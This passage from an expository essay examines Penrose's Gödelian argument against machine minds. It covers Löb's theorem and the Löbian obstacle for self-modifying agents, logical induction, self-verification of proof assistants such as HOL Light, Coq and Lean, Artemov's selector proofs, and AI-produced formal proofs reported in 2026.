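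Stern's analysis suggests that Penrose's restriction to P-sentences would not rescue the argument. Stern finds that two steps fail when the two principles are limited to sentences of arithmetic, which include all P-sentences. "I am F" is about human abilities, so it isn't a sentence of arithmetic.

- Step 2 fails because F′ proves a sentence S whenever F proves "if I am F, then S". That conditional isn't arithmetical either, so F can be perfectly reliable about arithmetic and still give F′ a false theorem.
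- Step 4 fails because a system that contains every human method for arithmetic needn't be able to prove a conditional about what humans can do.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, instead used a theory, DTK, in which truth and knowability can apply to sentences about truth and knowability, but some sentences, such as paradoxical ones, count as "indeterminate" and don't obey the usual rules. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2022) explains that Koellner rejects two steps, again steps 2 and 4, because they apply the rules for truth and knowability to indeterminate sentences. Koellner also proved that DTK yields Gödel's 1951 conclusion, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, but can't prove or refute either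 half.

Corradini and Galvan think they can repair both steps by reading "I am F" as a claim about arithmetic alone. This weakens the conclusion to the claim that if F matches people in arithmetic, people know some truth outside arithmetic that F can't prove. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they add that a machine might surpass people in arithmetic, though people could then never know that it was consistent. The truth that F can't prove appears to be the conditional in step 4, which people reach by assuming that everything they know is true. That assumption is built into DTK, so the repaired argument can't show that people are entitled to it.

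In some consistent theories of truth, one can prove that the mind isn't a machine, but Stern's own example shows that such a proof may mean little. In his theory, the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") is neither true nor false, and the disjunction "the liar sentence or its negation" isn't true either. Any machine that uses ordinary logic proves this disjunction. The mind, which is assumed to know only truths, doesn't know it, so the mind isn't the machine. Stern finds this argument unconvincing because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

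Two other papers try to reframe the dispute. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) defends a Turing-machine version of Penrose's argument that doesn't use Gödel's theorem. But the critics never disputed Gödel's theorem, so removing it doesn't answer them. Against Penrose, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that Hilbert wanted, so machines have no blind spot about themselves. Roughly, the system checks a method for certifying its derivations one by one, instead of proving the single sentence Con(T). The paper accepts that a consistent system can't prove Con(T), which is the P-sentence Penrose is talking about.

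### An algorithm nobody could recognize

Penrose says the new argument was never his "real" reason for rejecting computational accounts of the mind, and that the simpler argument for claim G has always been enough for him. He thinks mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", rather than following some unfathomable algorithm.

Gödel took the possibility of an unfathomable algorithm seriously. In a 1972 summary quoted by Krajewski, he said that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, but that they could not prove it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct. According to Stern, later work supports part of this. William Reinhardt showed that, in formal theories of knowledge that exclude paradoxical sentences, a reasoner can't consistently be a machine and know which machine it is. Timothy Carlson showed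 in 2000 that such a reasoner can consistently be a machine and know that it is some machine.

Penrose grants that Gödel's machine is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, because it would have to handle P-sentences that standard set theory can't prove, an ability our ancestors didn't need to survive. He infers that natural selection must have favored a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity isn't computational. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a general capacity could be a program for learning.

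Penrose replies that if understanding were a simple program, people could know the program, and claim G would apply. But claim G excludes only programs that people know to be *sound*. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, points out that people can believe a program underlies their reasoning without having to believe its conclusions. A program can follow its rules correctly and still answer every statement P with the contradiction "P and not-P". Similarly, a robot's builders could know every detail of its training without knowing that the training produces only true beliefs.

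Krajewski also proves that if a computable recipe can take any sound machine and produce a sentence the machine doesn't prove, some of the recipe's answers must be false. If they were all true, a machine that listed them would be sound, and the recipe would have to produce an answer for that machine that wasn't on the list of all its answers. Penrose could avoid this by replying only to machines that he knows to be sound. But to do so for every sound machine, he would need a non-computable ability to recognize them, which is what he set out to prove.

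### Mistakes and beliefs that can change

McDermott thought Penrose's argument could be answered more simply. Mathematicians make mistakes, he argued, so they aren't running a sound algorithm. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem went uncorrected for eleven years. Penrose accepts that mathematicians often make mistakes, but he is interested in what they could see in principle. He says their errors can be corrected and measured against an impersonal standard. Kempe's attempt even supplied an important ingredient of the 1976 proof. Penrose warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

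Penrose is right that pointing to people's ordinary mistakes is a weak defense. Chalmers declined to use it, since it would imply that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences only because they are unsound, which he found implausible.

*Shadows of the Mind* also tries to rule out this escape for robots. In McDermott's description, the method simulates a huge number of copies of the robot in different environments and keeps the unassailable claims that most of them agree on. If the mistakes are rare, random and independent, the vote should remove them. Penrose also argues that only finitely many claims matter, and says it would take a "conspiracy" for errors to survive every such filter. McDermott objects that the argument requires a reasoner that believes in its own soundness, and a crowd of simulated robots isn't one. Voting also can't remove a mistake that all the copies make for the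 same reason. Frege's inconsistent system was that kind of mistake, since its principles looked right.

None of this addresses McCarthy's robot, which treats its own consistency as an assumption it may have to withdraw. Penrose asks how computational beings could approach a standard that is beyond computation. The crude program that classifies every computation as running forever until that computation halts already approaches such a standard. It eventually classifies every P-sentence correctly, though it cannot determine when it has done so, and it needs no new physics.

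Penrose says that mathematicians, given enough time and perseverance, can normally tell whether their arguments are correct. A computer can also check whether a proof follows from given axioms. But McCarthy thought that people who trust the axioms themselves are making a judgment they might later take back. To answer him, Penrose would have to show that some of these judgments are beyond revision. Instead, he says he will "take it as read" that an ideal notion of human proof exists and is sound.

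## How far a reasoning program can vouch for itself

Penrose takes it as obvious that mathematicians trust their methods of proof, since the whole point of a proof is to "instil belief". A program that works in a formal system T can formalize part of this trust. For any given string of symbols and sentence φ, it can prove "if this string is a proof of φ, then φ". If the string is a proof, the program can repeat it to prove φ, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, a finite check shows this, and the conditional holds because its first half is false.

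It is harder for the program to rely on proofs it hasn't examined, because it would have to assert "if T proves φ, then φ" when the proof could be any string. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove this statement only when T also proves φ.

### Löb's theorem

*If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.*

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few lines. Suppose T proves the conditional, and let U be T with "not φ" added as an axiom.

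1. U has both the conditional and "not φ", so U proves "T does not prove φ".
2. If U were inconsistent, T would prove φ, because deriving a contradiction from "not φ" is a way of proving φ. This is elementary enough for U to prove it too.
3. Putting these together, U proves that U is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is therefore inconsistent.
5. By step 2, T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself, which makes the assurance unnecessary. If φ is "0 = 1", the conditional is equivalent to Con(T), and the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also applies to sentences that look harmless, so Peano arithmetic can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it can prove the conjecture itself.

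### Approving a successor

This becomes a practical problem for a program that rewrites itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied programs that will approve building other programs very like themselves. The work grew partly out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

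Suppose a program acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and the same T but runs much faster. Both choose from a fixed, finite list of actions. The successor will take action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b is safe, the original program needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to settle every action on the list in advance, which would leave little point in building the successor.

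The program can't approve a successor with exactly the same axioms, even though there has never been any reason to doubt those axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

Starting with a stronger system helps, but only for a limited number of successors. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the simple reflection principle "if T₀ proves S, then S" added, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. A program that works in T₃ has the axioms it needs to approve a successor that works in T₂. That successor can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The third successor faces the original problem, because it can't approve another program that works in Peano arithmetic. Starting from T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred successors, but each would have a weaker system than the program that built it, when the program is supposed to improve itself. Yudkowsky and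 Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

People don't meet such a strict standard either. A mathematician trusts her students' future work without first proving that all of it will be right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results in which agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome preserve their own properties in this way.

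### Confidence without proof

A program can also assign a probability to its own consistency. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues worked out a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, which they summarized in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

They picture the program's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the program sets new prices while a separate process goes on listing theorems of T. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. (This applies to traders whose strategies a computer can carry out reasonably fast.)

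Assume that T is consistent, and let Cₙ be the sentence "no proof in T of at most 10ⁿ symbols ends in a contradiction". For large enough n, such a program is almost certain of Cₙ by day n, long before anyone could check all the strings. To see why, suppose the price of Cₙ on day n were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for it to pay a dollar, and then buy another. Each share would eventually pay, because T can prove Cₙ by going through a finite number of strings. The trader would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk, so the profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor's prices don't allow. So from some day on, the price of Cₙ on day n stays at 90 cents or more, and the same argument works for 99 cents. It also works with any computable function in place of 10ⁿ.

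This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which is about the single sentence Con(T) that covers proofs of every length. T can prove each Cₙ, though the proof may be long, but it can't prove Con(T). The program is a logical inductor, so its probability for Con(T) settles at a value below 1, as it does for any sentence that T can't prove.

This is a graded version of the default assumption McCarthy's approach suggests. But the guarantee assumes that T is consistent. If the shortest contradiction in T took 10⁵⁰ symbols to derive, the program might assign just as high a probability to T's consistency until it found the contradiction, so someone who already doubted T would learn little from that probability.

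### Checking the checkers

The same question arises for *proof assistants*, programs that mathematicians already use to write proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks every step. In HOL Light, one such assistant, the kernel has only about 400 lines of code. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel, leaving out the part that handles definitions.

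Gödel's theorem stops HOL Light from proving its own consistency, so Harrison proved two results close to that. The first is that the logic is consistent without its axiom that an infinite set exists. All the collections in this weaker logic can be finite, and the full logic has an infinite set large enough to hold them all, so it can prove the weaker one consistent. The full logic also includes the whole numbers, the sets of whole numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, and it can't prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these. For the second result, Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists, and the same proof then showed that the full logic, without the new axiom, is consistent.

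Each result depends on a system stronger than the one it justifies, as in the chain of successors. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built on Harrison's work to give this kind of logic a reflection principle that lets a user infer φ from "the formalized copy of the logic proves φ". This required an assumption meant to match the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a size of infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that such a cardinal exists.

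In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to verify a checker for Coq itself. They relied on a different kind of assumption, *normalization*, which means that every computation in Coq's core language eventually finishes. Normalization implies that the language is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Coq cannot prove normalization unless Coq is inconsistent.

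AI has since done some of this work. In October 2026 the proof assistant Lean began shipping with con-leche, an additional kernel written in Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and it assumes that the set theory is consistent.

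McCarthy wanted his robot to prove this kind of conditional, but this one applies to something much larger than a list of telephone numbers. It falls short of his proposal in one respect, because his robot reasons about its own beliefs, whereas Claude was reasoning about a tool, and its beliefs aren't a list of axioms in Lean.

A distinction Penrose drew in answering McDermott helps explain why the conditional is still useful. To guarantee a conclusion, one has to know both that somebody followed the rules correctly and that the rules are sound. A verified kernel deals with errors in following the rules, which do occur. In July 2026 a programming mistake led Lean's official kernel to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the logic was not at fault.

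The second worry remains, because con-leche's proof does not guarantee the rules. A mathematician who concludes from it that con-leche is consistent must already have believed in the set theory.

### Certifying derivations one at a time

*Provability of Consistency*, by the logician Sergei Artemov, defends machines against Penrose by certifying derivations one at a time. Artemov (2024) calls this method a *selector proof* in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*. It consists of a procedure that turns any derivation D into a proof that D doesn't end in a contradiction, and a proof that the procedure always works.

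He gives one for Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic can carry out:

1. Given a derivation D, the procedure finds the most complex sentence in it.
2. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, but there is a definition for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The procedure picks one that covers every sentence in D.
3. It then proves that the axioms in D are true in this sense and that each step preserves truth. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, D doesn't end in it.

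Peano arithmetic can prove that this always works, so it proves "for every D, Peano arithmetic proves that D doesn't end in a contradiction". To get from there to Con(T), it would have to drop the words "Peano arithmetic proves that". It could do so for any particular derivation, but doing so for all derivations at once requires the general principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

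*Provability of Consistency* also describes a much simpler procedure, which checks whether D ends in a contradiction. If it doesn't, the procedure writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction, from which anything follows, to prove that D doesn't end in one. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always works, but it works equally well for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it because it isn't based on a genuine argument for consistency. He adds that logicians already need informal judgment to decide that Con(T), rather than some contrived substitute, expresses consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means that the formal part of a selector proof doesn't distinguish a consistent system from an inconsistent one. The informal argument about truth is what persuades people, as Penrose would expect.

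Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed a limit to this method in 2019. Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of consistency for any consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic's own consistency statement. Suppose it had one for such a system U. If some derivation in U ended in a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove both that it did and that it didn't, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which would therefore prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is U". But U has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, so it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

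A selector proof yields a relative consistency result, like the one McCarthy's robot uses. For Peano arithmetic, that result is only "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it is consistent". In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) calls Kurahashi and Sinclaire's observation a firm upper limit on Artemov's program. He also shows that the method works for infinitely many sound systems stronger than Peano arithmetic, and suggests using it to find relative consistency results.

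Artemov's method lets a program certify any derivation it is given, but a program deciding whether to build a successor needs assurance about derivations that don't exist yet.

### Machine mathematics in 2026

Penrose expected the difference between people and computers to show in practice. Maudlin had argued that a person's lifetime output is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that a program with stored replies would need an absurdly large store, and that somebody with understanding would have to supply the right answers. He thought that a computer without genuine understanding would usually be "found out" under sensitive enough questioning. Klein had asked for feats that people perform more efficiently than robots, and Penrose suggested anything in which understanding matters. His example was a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood. Some were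 designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The set separated people from computers almost completely.

Research mathematics should be an even better test. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. This conjecture from the late 1970s is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size, and the proofs show that the permanent needs more than that. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with Lean versions, which certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require, and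 that both end in a diagonal argument, the kind Penrose used to obtain C_k(k).

Penrose's expectation has failed as a forecast of mathematical performance. Nobody could have stored the answer in these programs, because nobody knew it. The programs learned from the work of human mathematicians, as human mathematicians themselves do.

Anyone who relies on a Lean certificate must still trust that Lean's theory is consistent. It is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when one adds infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, and Lean can't prove that ZFC does unless Lean's own theory is inconsistent. A few days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the soundness of Lean's theory and bugs in the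 kernel among the issues people should urgently settle. He also pointed out that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that people who wanted to check the Riemann proof turned to con-leche.

Lean's strength also affects Penrose's example of P-sentences that standard set theory can't prove. One of these is the statement that standard set theory is consistent, which becomes provable once one adds an inaccessible cardinal. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same sentences in a class that includes all of arithmetic. A program that uses Lean can therefore prove this consistency statement. Penrose could reply that people chose Lean's axioms and gave them to the program.

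None of this refutes Penrose's in-principle argument. Every theorem that Lean certifies is a theorem of one formal system, and a computer could in principle find it by listing all the proofs in that system. Penrose never denied this. He claimed that people can go beyond any system they know to be sound, and proving more theorems in Lean doesn't test that claim.

Penrose rejected Maudlin's appeal to finite output because it would rule out inferring any physical theory from observation. Astronomers, he said, draw conclusions about the solar system from only finitely many observations. By the same standard, the proofs of 2026 are evidence against his wider view that mathematical understanding needs physics no computer can simulate.
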